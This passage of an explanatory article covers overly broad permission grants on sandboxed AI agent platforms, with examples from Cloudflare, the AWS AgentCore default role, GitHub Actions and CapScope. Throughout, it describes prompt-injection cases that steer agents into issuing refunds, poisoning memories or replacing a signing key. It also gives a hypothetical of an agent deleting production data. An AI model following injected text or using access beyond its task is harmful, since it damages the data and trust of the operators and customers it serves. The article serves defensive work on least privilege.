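# Misconfigured capability grants in sandboxed AI agent platforms

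## What a capability grant is and why a sandbox does not correct it

A capability grant, or grant, is a recorded permission for one AI agent to perform stated actions on a named resource, sometimes under conditions such as an expiry date. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, such as which file to open, which query to run, or what code to write and execute. A resource is anything that can be identified by name in a grant, such as a file path, a database table, a queue, a network host or another agent. For example, one grant might allow an agent to read the table of invoices, and another might allow it to send requests to one host until Friday.

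Grants matter most on sandboxed agent platforms, where the agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can reach only what the platform allows. The agent starts with little or no access, and an operator adds resources one at a time, so the operator doesn't have to list everything the agent shouldn't reach. The weakness is the list of grants, because the sandbox enforces it exactly as written. If an operator grants a whole database when the task needs only one table, the isolation still holds and no alarm goes off, but the agent can read the whole database.

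### How a platform hands out resources

Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers are a useful example because the company documents the mechanism in detail. Cloudflare runs its customers' code in small programs called Workers. One Worker, the loader, can create others, called Dynamic Workers, at run time from whatever code it receives, including code that a language model has just written. Each Dynamic Worker runs in an isolate, an instance of the JavaScript engine used in Google Chrome. Varda, Pai and Gupta report in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds, roughly a hundred times faster than a typical container. This speed can improve security. When containers are slow to start, developers are tempted to reuse one sandbox for several tasks, whereas an isolate starts quickly enough to be created for a single task and given only that task's grants.

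Besides the code, the loader passes in an `env` object, which holds the agent's resources, and a `globalOutbound` setting, which controls network access. When `globalOutbound` is `null`, any attempt to open a network connection throws an exception, but everything in `env` still works. Cloudflare's *Egress control* recommends this combination as the most secure design.

The resources in `env` arrive as bindings, which are grants in the form of ready-made handles that the platform places in the agent's environment. Cloudflare's *Bindings* gives the example of an agent that may post to one chat room. The developer writes a class with a single method, `post`, and the class runs in the loader, outside the sandbox. For each agent, the loader creates an instance with the room name, the API key and the bot's display name already filled in, and passes the agent a stub, which is a remote handle to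 that instance. The agent's code can call `post` with a message, but it cannot pick another room or read the key, because neither value enters the sandbox. It also cannot forge a stub for something else, because it can only get a stub by being given one.

In a second example on the same page, application code sets the scope of a binding. Many customers share one key-value store, and the developer wraps it in a class that adds a customer-specific prefix to every key, so that each agent sees its own customer's data. Without the prefix, the binding gives an agent access to any customer's record if the agent has the key. The sandbox runs both versions, and the isolate does not check the line of code that separates the customers.

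For code that needs ordinary HTTP, the loader can route every outbound request through a gateway that inspects, rewrites or blocks it. Varda and colleagues prefer bindings where there is a choice. Filtering at a gateway requires interpreting the full meaning of each request, while a wrapper contains only the functions the developer put there. Cloudflare's own sample gateway, for example, attaches a credential to requests for one host and forwards all other requests unchanged, so a developer who copies it without adding a restriction gives the code open network access.

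Even the closed starting position depends on a setting. Pai and Reznykova write in *Project Think* that Dynamic Workers begin with "almost no ambient authority", and they mention `globalOutbound: null` alongside this claim. According to the API reference in Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers*, if the developer omits that line, the new Worker inherits its parent's network access, which usually means the full public Internet. Novita AI, another sandbox provider, turns Internet access on by default in every sandbox, so a reader can't tell from the word "sandbox" on a product page whether the code inside has network access.

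The loader can keep a Dynamic Worker warm under an ID and reuse it for later requests, and Cloudflare tells developers to choose a new ID whenever the code or configuration changes. An operator who corrects a grant by removing bindings from `env` but keeps the old ID may go on running an isolate that still has those bindings.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Most software has ambient authority, which is access that comes from the account or machine it runs on rather than from a specific grant. A script on an office laptop, for example, can open every file that the user who started it can open, though nobody granted the script access to those files.

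Capabilities date from the 1960s, when many people's programs began to share one computer. Researchers at MIT proposed in 1966 that each computation should carry a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and stated whether the computation could read, write or execute it. The computation could not use anything absent from the list. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. The usual alternative is an access control list, which is kept with the object and lists who may use it.

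In practice much turns on how a program refers to a resource. Under ambient authority the program supplies a name, such as a path or a web address, and the system checks whether the account behind the program has access. Whoever can influence the name can then steer the access. Cloudflare, in an older post on bindings, gives the example of a web application that fetches a profile picture from any address a user types in. The server sits on an internal network, so its requests also reach internal services that the user should never see. If the application reaches those services only through bindings, no address leads to them, and the general-purpose fetch function cannot touch them. (The post admits an exception for Workers that stand in front of a customer's own origin server.)

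Bindings also remove a chore that leads people to grant wide access. Connecting a service to a resource normally means pointing the service at the resource, then configuring the resource to accept the service. Cloudflare observes that developers tend to forget the second step until something fails in production, and many end up giving every service access to everything. A binding does both steps at once, and Cloudflare's current documentation calls it "a permission and an API in one piece". But this also means that a single line can grant access that is too wide, and there is no second step at which someone might notice the mistake.

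In that older post, Cloudflare conceded that bindings were not yet a complete capability system because a Worker could not pass a binding to another Worker. Dynamic Workers supply much of what was missing. The loader passes live object references across the sandbox boundary, and Cloudflare now says its custom bindings follow a capability-based security model.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to misuse it by someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write any file in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. When one user named the company's billing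 file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it.

The compiler had too much access for its task, since it needed one file and held a licence for a whole directory. Hardy instead attributes the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which it was using for which file. He refuses to blame the code, which was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Repairs within the old scheme went badly. A check for the directory name would have blocked legitimate uses, and a check for the billing file would have missed other sensitive files in the same directory. The rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen boolean operators.

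Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file alone and have each user supply a capability for the debugging output. Narrowing the compiler's licence without requiring the user's capability would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have directed the debugging output to the statistics file and ruined it. Narrowing a grant limits the damage a confused deputy can do but does not remove the confusion.

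Agents that handle other people's text are in the compiler's position nearly all the time. They read tickets, web pages and emails from people who hold none of their grants, and some of that text may work as a prompt injection, meaning that the agent takes it for an instruction. Hardy's remedy only partly applies here. Tymshare's user could have passed the compiler a capability for one output file, but a customer who writes a support ticket passes only words, and the model decides which of its own bindings to use in response. Anyone who manages to steer the model can steer it towards any binding it holds, so the number of bindings becomes the practical limit on the harm.

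### Granted, required and excess access

That set can be written down. Call a permission to perform one action on one resource a pair, such as (read, invoices table). The granted access *G* is the set of all pairs that the agent's grants allow. The required access *R* is the set of pairs that its task needs. The excess access is the difference:

*E = G \ R*, the pairs in *G* that are not in *R*.

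Least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protection mechanisms, means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. In this notation, *G* should equal *R*, which leaves *E* empty. Under another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, designers should start from no access and specify the conditions that permit it, instead of starting from full access and specifying exclusions. A platform with an empty `env` and a closed network satisfies fail-safe defaults completely, but it can still violate least privilege as soon as someone adds a grant.

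If *R* contains a pair that *G* lacks, the agent hits a permission error, often on its first run, and somebody fixes it. An excess pair in *G* produces no error. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that faults in the design of protection mechanisms go unnoticed in normal use because normal users do not try improper paths, and the same applies to grants. An operator who responds only to errors will repeatedly widen access and never be prompted to narrow it.

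A hypothetical company has a billing-support agent that reads tickets from one queue, looks up accounts in one database table and writes proposed replies to one drafts folder for staff to check. The agent needs only three pairs of operation and resource, but its operator grants it read access to all 40 ticket queues, read and write access to all 25 tables, and write access to all 40 drafts folders.

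| Resource | Required pairs | Granted pairs | Excess pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket queues (40) | 1 (read) | 40 (read) | 39 |
| Database tables (25) | 1 (read) | 50 (read and write) | 49 |
| Drafts folders (40) | 1 (write) | 40 (write) | 39 |
| Total | 3 | 130 | 127 |

The agent works well with these grants and uses 3 of the 130 pairs on an ordinary day. The company publishes one of the other 39 drafts folders on its public help site. The count of 127 unused pairs does not distinguish that folder from the rest.

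### Broken isolation and permitted access

A sandboxed agent can do damage when its code breaks the isolation and reaches something outside its grants, or when it uses access that the operator granted. Different people have to prevent these two failures, with different tools.

Broken isolation is mostly the vendor's problem. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that every sandboxing mechanism has bugs and that security bugs are more common in V8, the engine behind isolates, than in a typical hypervisor, the software layer that separates virtual machines. They list Cloudflare's countermeasures, including security patches within hours, a second sandbox around the first, and defences against Spectre, a class of attack that leaks data through the processor's behaviour. These measures are meant to keep code from getting past the boundary, but they don't address whether the billing-support agent should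 hold a binding to 25 tables.

When an agent uses access it has been granted, every component works as designed. The agent calls a binding, the platform finds it in `env`, the call succeeds, and the log shows a normal request. The result can still be a security violation. Saltzer and Schroeder count a release of information as unauthorized when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, even if the system's rules allowed it. They also warn that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", may create false confidence in the whole system.

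A sandboxed agent's residual risk is the risk that remains when the isolation works perfectly. Then all of the agent's direct actions lie inside *G*, so a stronger sandbox cannot lower the residual risk, but a smaller *G* usually can. Suppose the billing-support agent runs without network access in a bug-free isolate. It can still copy a row from any of the 25 tables into the folder that feeds the help site, where anyone can read it. Cutting *G* to the three required pairs would prevent this, but the agent could still misread the right ticket or put one customer's details into a draft for another.

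Pai and Reznykova say that grants made resource by resource change the developer's question to "what exactly do we want this thing to be able to do?" That is a better question than how to restrain a general-purpose machine. They also look forward to agents that enforce security "through architecture rather than behavior", but the architecture enforces the grants as configured, even if they are careless or are defaults that nobody chose deliberately, like the default roles in Amazon's AgentCore platform.

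### Why a written instruction is not a limit

An operator can add "write only to the billing drafts folder" to the agent's standing instructions, but this does not narrow the grants. *G* still contains 130 pairs, and each of the 127 excess calls would still succeed if the agent made it. The instruction probably makes a stray write less likely, which might be enough for a long time if the agent only reads text without malicious instructions. But the model receives the instruction as text in the same input as the customer's ticket, so it may follow a prompt injection in the ticket instead.

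The nearest precedent is a distinction that Saltzer and Schroeder drew about computers that could not stop a determined user from reading everything on them. Many of those machines had features for preventing mistakes, which could provide enough control that any breach was probably deliberate. Saltzer and Schroeder still held that it would be wrong to claim these features provided any security. They were writing about 1970s operating systems, but if anything the point is stronger for a language model, whose response to instructions is much less predictable than a file-protection switch. An instruction to an agent is also a mistake-prevention feature, with some value against accidents, but it cannot be relied on to stop a deliberate attempt.

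The sentence limits the agent only if the operator enforces it outside the model. One way is per-call authorization, which checks each tool call and its actual argument values before the call runs. The other is to narrow the binding itself. For example, Cloudflare's chat-room agent needs no instruction to stay in its room, because its `post` method takes a message but no room parameter.

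## How grants come out wider than the task needs

Grants come out too wide in a fairly small number of ways, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) puts most of them under one heading. The taxonomy lists 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Its fifth entry, "Excessive Permissions / Overexposure", covers tools with broader permissions than their function requires. Examples include a file tool that can read and write a whole home directory when it needs only one project folder, and a research agent that can connect to any outside domain.

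The paper lists a threat only if someone has carried it out, in a laboratory or in production. For this entry, it cites a security company's list of risks and an attack from a benchmark. These are reasonable evidence that attackers can exploit the error, but they don't show how often operators make it. The entry is also too coarse for a reviewer, because it doesn't distinguish an asterisk in a grant, which is easy to spot, from a folder that has filled up since its approval, a change that isn't visible in the grant.

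### Errors in the wording of a grant

A wildcard is a pattern, such as an asterisk, that matches many resources or actions at once. The platform compares the pattern with the text of each name, whatever the resource behind the name contains. Suppose the billing-support agent needs one ticket queue, and its operator adds an asterisk to cover an archive of the same queue:

```
Needed:   read   tickets/billing, tickets/billing-archive
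Granted:  read   tickets/billing*
```

The pattern also matches `tickets/billing-legal` and any future queue whose name starts the same way. A folder grant that covers everything under the folder has the same effect without an asterisk.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides a ready-made policy for people who build agents on its AgentCore platform. The policy lets its holder assign a role, meaning a set of permissions, to an AWS service if the role's name contains `BedrockAgentCore`. If an administrator happens to put that string in the name of a powerful role, the policy covers that role too.

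The sign of this error is an asterisk, or a prefix that ends partway through a name instead of at a separator such as a slash. A reviewer should list the names the pattern matches today, then check who can create new names that match it.

An operator can also name the wrong resource. Production and staging copies of a system often have nearly identical names, and a developer who is testing a new version of the agent may pick the wrong one from a list:

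```
Needed:   read   accounts-staging
Granted:  read   accounts-prod
```

This grant looks well scoped, with one action, one resource and no wildcard. It may not cause a runtime error either. On a platform that delivers grants as bindings, the agent's code refers to the table by a local name such as `ACCOUNTS`, and the real name appears only in the configuration. The code runs just as well against production, perhaps better, because the production table has realistic data. A reviewer can catch the mistake by checking whether the resource and the agent belong to the same environment. This requires comparing full identifiers, including the account number, because the two copies of the table may have the same display name.

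Write access where the task needs only read access usually comes from actions that a platform or a developer has bundled together:

```
Needed:   read          accounts
Granted:  read, write   accounts
```

An AWS security blog post describes an agent that needs to read stored files. The right permission is `s3:GetObject`, which allows reading, but developers' own roles often contain `s3:*`, which allows every action in the storage service, including deletion. The MCP-38 entry describes a customer-service bot that only needs to read a customer database but has full rights to create, read, update and delete records. In this scenario, an attacker's prompt makes the bot issue refunds. A reviewer can find excess permissions, such as an unneeded right to write, by checking whether each verb in the grant matches a step in the task.

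### Errors in who holds the grant

Set-up tools often generate a default role so that a new agent works on its first run. The tool's developers had to decide on the role's contents before anyone knew the agent's task, so they tended to include whatever an agent might plausibly need:

```
Needed:   read   image billing-agent
Granted:  read   image *               (generated at set-up)
```

Such a role is harmless enough in an empty test account. The error happens when the agent moves to production and keeps the role, often without anyone deciding that it should. The signs are a machine-generated name and permissions that nobody approved.

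Several agents may also share one grant, because one role is easier to maintain than ten:

```
Needed:   agent A: read tickets        agent B: write drafts
Granted:  agents A and B: read tickets, write drafts
```

Shared grants are hard to review because each permission in the role is necessary for at least one agent. A reviewer who compares the role with the logs finds every permission in use and may conclude that nothing is excessive. The excess is visible only when the reviewer checks each agent separately, and it grows quickly as agents are added. If ten agents each need three pairs of action and resource, with no overlap, a shared role has 30 pairs and gives each agent 27 that it doesn't need, or 270 excess pairs in total. Reviewers can spot a shared grant by looking for a role with more than one agent attached, or a log in which several agents appear under one name.

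MCP-38 describes a similar problem in tool servers that many clients share. Such a server may process a request from a client with few permissions using all the permissions it has accumulated for its clients.

An agent can also inherit the full access of the person who runs it. In this case nobody writes a grant at all, and the agent simply has its operator's ambient authority:

```
Needed:   read   projects/invoices
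Granted:  everything that the developer's login can open
```

A coding assistant on a developer's own machine takes its credentials from the local environment, so it commonly gets wider access than its task needs. According to AWS, developers often give agents their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. Those roles are wide because they were meant for people. An administrator role allows deletion because the developer is expected to recognise production data and think before deleting it. An agent with the same role doesn't reliably make that judgement, and it can make thousands of calls in a few seconds.

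A sandbox prevents this inheritance only if nobody passes the developer's home directory or environment variables into it. A reviewer can spot this error by finding a configuration file that names a personal profile, or logs that record the agent's actions under a person's name.

### Grants that become too wide after approval

Some grants are correct when an operator approves them and become excessive later. The simplest case is a grant that outlives its purpose:

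```
March:  read, write   repository docs   (agent corrects typing errors)
June:   read, write   repository docs   (correction feature removed)
```

The granted access *G* has stayed the same while the required access *R* has shrunk. Shen, Toyoda and Leung describe a similar scenario, in which a tool server starts with read-only access to code repositories and gains write access for a new feature. The developers later retire the feature but leave the permission in place, so someone who steals the server's credentials also gets write access. AWS describes the same habit among its customers, who add permissions one at a time as an agent gains tools and seldom remove those it no longer uses.

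It is hard to notice when a grant becomes excessive because the grant itself doesn't change. The agent's code changes instead, possibly in another team's repository, where no one has a reason to check the list of grants. Reviewers can look for grants with no expiry date, no current owner, or no recorded use for several months.

A resource can also gain contents after the operator has approved access to it:

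```
March:  read   shared/reports   (12 sales summaries)
June:   read   shared/reports   (12 sales summaries, 1 payroll file)
```

An operator may approve an agent's access to twelve sales summaries, but if the grant covers the whole folder, the agent can also read a payroll file that a colleague saves there later. The same thing happens when a grant covers a database table and a developer adds a column for bank details. Comparing old and new versions of the grant doesn't reveal the added access, because the text is identical and only the resource has changed since approval. It helps a reviewer to know who else can write to the resource, since a folder that fifty people use is likely to collect something the agent shouldn't see.

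### The AgentCore starter toolkit

The best-documented example of a generated default role comes from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents. Each user session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate processor, memory and files. AWS also published a starter toolkit, a command-line program that sets up what a new agent needs, including a container image of the agent's code and files, a memory store and an execution role. The execution role determines what the agent can do with other AWS services, so it is effectively the agent's list of grants.

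If a developer doesn't name a role, the toolkit creates one. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined this role and reported it to AWS on 17 November 2025. Four of the role's statements used wildcards where a specific resource name would have worked.

The first statement allowed the agent to read and write `memory/*`, which matches every agent memory in the AWS account. These memories hold conversations between agents and their users, so one agent could read what users had told another, or plant false entries that would affect the other agent's later answers. The agent needed the ID of the other memory, but this was weak protection because another statement in the same role gave access to files that could contain the ID.

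A similar wildcard let the agent use any code interpreter in the account. Code interpreters are separate sandboxes where agents run code, and each acts under its own role. An agent with few permissions could therefore run code with the permissions of a more powerful interpreter, if the account had one.

For container images, the pattern `repository/*` covered every image in the account's registry, including images for workloads unrelated to agents. Images contain source code and configuration, and sometimes secrets that a developer left in them.

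The last of the four wildcards, `runtime/*`, let the agent start any other agent in the account and send it a request. An agent that handled harmless public data could therefore call one with administrative access.

No microVM failed in any of this, but the isolation has little effect on access to the role. AWS warns in its documentation that any code inside the microVM can obtain the role's credentials.

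Palo Alto Networks gave the finding a memorable name, "Agent God Mode", and in the same article advertises its products for finding agents with too many privileges. That commercial interest is a reason for caution about how urgent the company considers the problem, but the central finding doesn't depend on the company's judgement. The wildcards are in the text of the role, and AWS agreed about what they mean. In the statement that Unit 42 quotes, AWS describes the roles as having a "flat permission structure" that does not follow least privilege, and adds that they "should never be used in a production system".

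*AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) gives some further support. Torkura co-founded Mitigant, another security vendor, which reproduced the problem with two agents it had set up itself. Unit 42 had demonstrated the reach of the image and memory statements, and Mitigant's test used all four policy statements. Neither company describes an attack on a real customer, so the case shows what the role permitted but not whether anyone has abused it.

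### What AWS changed

AWS answered the report a day later, asked for more details in December and provided clarifications on 28 January 2026. The change Unit 42 describes was to the documentation, where AWS added a warning that the default roles were "designed for development and testing purposes" and advised customers to write their own roles for production.

In September 2025, before the report, AWS's *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit* recommended the default way of deploying an agent and labelled it "Suitable for production". The label referred to how AWS builds and hosts the agent's image, not to the role, but a developer who followed the recommendation without naming a role would also have received the wildcards.

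AWS has since changed the wording again. In June 2026, its *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* applied the warning to policies created by the AgentCore CLI, the newer command-line tool that AWS now recommends for new projects. The current version warns against using broad "deployment permissions" in production. These belong to the person or system that installs the agent and are separate from the execution role that the agent uses while running. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* gives the plainest instruction about generated roles, telling operators not to use CLI-generated policies in production and to avoid wildcard resources.

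Two current AWS sample roles are narrower than the role Unit 42 examined. One is for agents that run directly on AgentCore Runtime. The other, in AWS's *Security and access controls*, is for the harness, a newer service in which AWS manages the program around the model and the customer configures it.

| Resource | Automatic role examined by Unit 42 | Current sample role for AgentCore Runtime | Current sample role for the harness |
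|---|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | Every memory in the account | No statement | Memories whose names begin with the agent's prefix |
| Code interpreters | Every interpreter | No statement | Interpreters that AWS owns |
| Private container images | Every repository | Every repository in one region of the account | One named repository, if the customer supplies an image |
| Other agents' runtimes | Every runtime | No statement | No statement |

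The sample for AgentCore Runtime still has the image wildcard, and an operator in a hurry will copy it. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit's guide to roles, includes the same wildcard but recommends naming a single repository for production. The guide omits the memory, interpreter and runtime statements that Unit 42 saw, but the toolkit may attach a different policy from the one printed there, and new documentation doesn't change roles that already exist in customers' accounts. An operator who has used the toolkit should therefore check the role itself. The name of every automatically created role starts with `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime`.

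The harness sample is better, though its memory statement still relies on a prefix, with the pattern `harness_<abbreviated agent name>_*`. If one agent's abbreviation were `billing` and another's `billing_eu`, the first agent's pattern would match both agents' memories. Both sample roles also allow the agent to invoke every foundation model in every region. AWS points this out for the harness and recommends listing specific models or routes. Harness sessions also run on the public network unless the customer configures a private one.

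When a developer deploys a harness without naming a role, the AgentCore CLI still creates one automatically, with permissions for the features the developer has configured. In principle this is sounder than the toolkit's approach, because the grants are based on some information about the task. But the CLI can't limit the grants to the specific memories or repositories the task needs if the developer hasn't specified them, and AWS tells customers to replace wildcards with specific resources for production.

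By March 2026, customers could also limit access to AgentCore Memory with resource-based policies, which are attached to the memory store rather than to the caller's role. Jinno set out to test these in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*. Such a policy can refuse a caller whose role contains a wildcard, because in AWS an explicit denial overrides any permission. An operator who can't immediately rewrite an old role could use one to protect the most sensitive memories.

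AWS lists access controls among the customer's responsibilities. That is defensible, since only the customer knows the task, but it is harder to defend when a tool writes the controls for the customer.

### Why excess access lasts

A company that publishes a set-up tool has a strong reason to make its default role broad. If the role is too narrow, every new customer whose agent needs something extra gets an error in the first hour, and some of them give up. Nobody complains about a role that is too wide, because the agent works. Operators who write their own grants face the same incentive on a smaller scale.

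Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applies to forgotten permissions but not to overly broad ones. If somebody forgets an entry in a list of permissions, the system refuses a legitimate request and the user reports it, whereas a forgotten entry in a list of exclusions may go unnoticed. Agent platforms that start from no access use a list of permissions, so they have this advantage when an entry is forgotten. But the asterisk in `tickets/billing*` makes the entry too broad, which fails like a forgotten exclusion because the system allows something it should refuse and no one has a reason to report it.

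Fixing visible errors also produces some of the silent ones. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied what administrators do when a legitimate user can't get in. A correct fix grants only the access the user should have, but administrators often granted too much. In 38.1% of cases, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration. The study covers human administrators of conventional systems, so the exact rate may not carry over to AI agents, though the pressure to make the error message disappear surely does.

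Suppose an operator writes 100 grants and makes 10 too narrow and 10 too wide. Within a few weeks, the agents have run into all 10 narrow grants and the operator has widened them. If these fixes overshoot at about the rate Xu and colleagues found, four of them are now too wide, which leaves 14 wrong grants, all too wide. The operator had no bias towards wide grants at the start and only corrected the errors that came to light.

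In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou identify uninformative logs as one of the main reasons administrators grant too much access. An administrator who sees only "access denied" has to guess which setting is responsible, and the quickest way to test a guess is to widen permissions until the request succeeds. An agent platform can make a narrow fix much easier by reporting the exact action and resource it refused. The operator can then allow only that action on that resource, if the task needs it.

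Agents can make missing grants, like excess ones, hard to notice. A conventional program that can't read a table stops with an error. An agent chooses its steps at run time, so if it has excess access, it may find a copy of the data in another table and finish the job. The operator never learns that the intended grant was missing, and the task now depends on access that nobody meant to provide. When a reviewer later compares the grants with the logs, access to the second table will look necessary.

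An agent is also more likely than conventional software to use access it doesn't need. A conventional program makes only the calls in its code, so a permission the code doesn't use stays unused unless an attacker takes over the program. A developer reading an agent's code can see which tools are available but not which ones the model will choose. AWS therefore advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has. In one of its hypothetical cases, an agent assigned to clear out temporary files mistakes production data for temporary data and deletes it, with no attacker involved.

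## Choosing how finely to grant access

An operator can write one list of grants for a whole platform or separate lists for each role, agent, task or sub-agent, and can also check each call as the agent makes it. The choice matters because all the agents and tasks that share a list get every grant on it.

### Units that a list of grants can cover

Suppose the company with the billing-support agent now runs ten agents in three departments. Each agent handles four kinds of task and divides each task among three sub-agents. The agents have 15 tools between them.

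| Unit | Lists to maintain | What the grants can separate | What they can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform | 1 | Actions that no agent should take from all other actions | One agent from another |
| Role (here, a department) | 3 | Finance agents from support agents | Two agents in one department |
| Agent | 10 | The billing-support agent from the refunds agent | An agent's different tasks |
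| Task | 40 | Answering a ticket from closing an account | The sub-agent that reads the ticket from the one that writes the reply |
| Sub-agent | 120 | The reader from the writer | A $20 refund to the customer from a $20,000 refund to a stranger |
| Call | 15 sets of rules, one per tool | Those two refunds | An honest call from an injected call with the same values |

One person can write and review ten lists, but nobody is likely to keep 120 up to date by hand, because a change to one task can affect several of them. Systems that grant access more finely than per agent therefore tend to generate the lists, using a model, a classifier or a record of past runs. The operator spends less time writing grants but has to decide how far to trust whatever generates them.

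The levels can also be combined. A coarse list can limit what any narrower list may contain, so a mistake in a generated list can't grant access beyond what the coarse list allows.

### A permission that every step shares

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a code repository, is conventional automation, but sharing one list of permissions causes the same problem there. A job is a sequence of steps, many of which run third-party code. GitHub gives each job a token, a temporary credential whose permissions the developer can set for the whole job but not for a single step. A permission that one step needs is therefore available to every step in the job.

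*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025, since updated with data from October 2026) describes a job with three steps. The first copies the repository's code, the second lists the files that a pull request (a proposed change to the code) would alter, and the third checks those files and comments on the pull request. Only the third step needs to write to pull requests. The developer follows GitHub's advice and gives the job just two permissions, to read the code and to write to pull requests. All three steps receive both, so the step that lists files can also approve the pull request.

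That step uses `tj-actions/changed-files`, which an attacker compromised in March 2025. The compromised version exposed credentials such as API keys and affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

Moazen and colleagues measured how common this problem is in 12,915 jobs from popular repositories by estimating which permissions each step needed. They counted a job as overprivileged if some step would get a permission it didn't need even when the job had only the permissions it needed to run. They found that 5,986 jobs, or 46.3%, were overprivileged. Most of the others had only one step to assess, or none. Among the 6,175 jobs with at least two steps they could assess, 97% were overprivileged.

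Much of this excess is harmless. Of the 39 jobs the researchers ran, 38 were overprivileged, but only 14 still counted as overprivileged after they excluded read permissions that anyone has on a public repository. Write access better indicates risk. In 42 overprivileged jobs from 20 popular repositories, on average six steps per job had write access and only one needed it.

Granite, the system the researchers built, keeps the real token away from the steps and gives each one an identifier that is valid only while the step runs. A separate controller holds the token, looks up that step's permissions and forwards only the requests they allow. The researchers staged ten attacks that succeeded on the ordinary system, and Granite stopped all ten. It added 7.9% to the average step's running time. It also broke one of the 48 jobs they tried, and eight more failed with or without it.

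The larger drawback is upkeep. The step that lists files needs permission to read pull requests when a pull request starts the job, but needs none when a direct change to the code starts it. Granite therefore keeps a separate entry for each combination of step and triggering event. It drafts these entries by recording which permissions the steps use in trial runs. A developer then has to review the drafts, and the recording has to be repeated if the job's structure changes.

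Splitting the job into three would avoid the new machinery, but jobs don't share files, so the developer would have to pass every result along explicitly. Issuing a separate token to each step doesn't work, because GitHub still exposes the job's token to every step.

Granite can't stop a step from misusing its own permissions or interfering with other steps. For example, a malicious step without write access to the repository can alter a file on the shared disk, and a later step that legitimately has write access may then commit that file.

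### Scoping by role and by task

Companies usually grant permissions by role because issuing new ones to an employee for every task would take too long. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions for that task. Noyan (2026) measured the benefit of this approach in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*.

The data consists of 600 task descriptions for the six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions the task needs, out of a possible 15. Noyan weighted the permissions at three, two or one points according to risk, so an agent that holds all 15 has an exposure of 31 points. The role ceiling was a fixed list of permissions for each department. The task classifier was a small language model that predicted the necessary permissions from the description. The agent received only the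 permissions that were on its department's list and that the classifier had predicted.

The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the exposure on 100 tasks that the classifier had not seen in training. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

This measure counts every removal as a gain, even when the task needed the permission. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Adding the role ceiling raised that to 23% by blocking necessary permissions in two more tasks. The ceiling had no other effect, because the classifier alone had already removed 84.2%. A ceiling could still be worth keeping in case an attacker manipulates the task description and the classifier grants too much, but the experiment used only legitimate tasks, so it did not measure that protection.

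After the classifier had run, agents still held 4.89 points of exposure on average. Only 0.53 points were excess, and the tasks required the other 4.36. Even a perfect classifier would have to leave that access in place, and a prompt injection could misuse it.

At comparable settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission less often than the small model did, in 11% of tasks. But it granted an unnecessary one more often, in 42% of tasks compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided in advance that a deployable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions.

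Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the classifier. One permission, `database_read`, accounted for 34% of the weighted excess because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting work into smaller units doesn't help if the grant still covers a whole database.

Rules against dangerous combinations had the same problem. One rule removed web requests from any agent that could also read uploaded files. When Noyan applied the rules to whole department lists in advance, without the classifier, this rule blocked 31.1% of the data and analytics department's legitimate tasks. None of those tasks needed to read an uploaded file, but every department's list included that permission.

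### CapScope's grants for each sub-agent

A list that fits the task exactly can still be too wide for the sub-agents that share it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that gives each sub-agent its own list.

In one example, a developer asks a coding agent to repair a login module that fails its tests. An orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, sends one sub-agent to run the tests and another to edit the source code. Someone has planted an instruction in the test output to replace a signing key in the source. Because the task requires editing the source, a policy for the whole task has to grant write access to both sub-agents, including the one that reads the planted instruction.

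A capability in CapScope is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where the effect type *e* is read, write or execute, and the scope predicate *φ* returns true or false for the arguments of a call. For files, the system first resolves any shortcuts that might lead elsewhere, then *φ* returns true if the resulting path lies in a given folder. For commands, *φ* checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run the test program `pytest` doesn't cover a second command attached to it. A capability covers a call if the effect types match and *φ* returns true.

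CapScope applies these capabilities in three stages:

1. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as the task's ceiling, which nothing the agent reads later can widen.
2. When the orchestrator creates a sub-agent, it proposes a list of capabilities. The system keeps a proposed capability (*e*, *φ′*) only if the ceiling contains some (*e*, *φ*) such as *φ* is true whenever *φ′* is true. It drops the rest.
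3. Before each call, the system checks the list of the agent that made it. The lists sit outside the model's context, and the check doesn't involve any judgement about whether the text behind the call was malicious.

For the login module, the ceiling and the test runner's list look like this:

```
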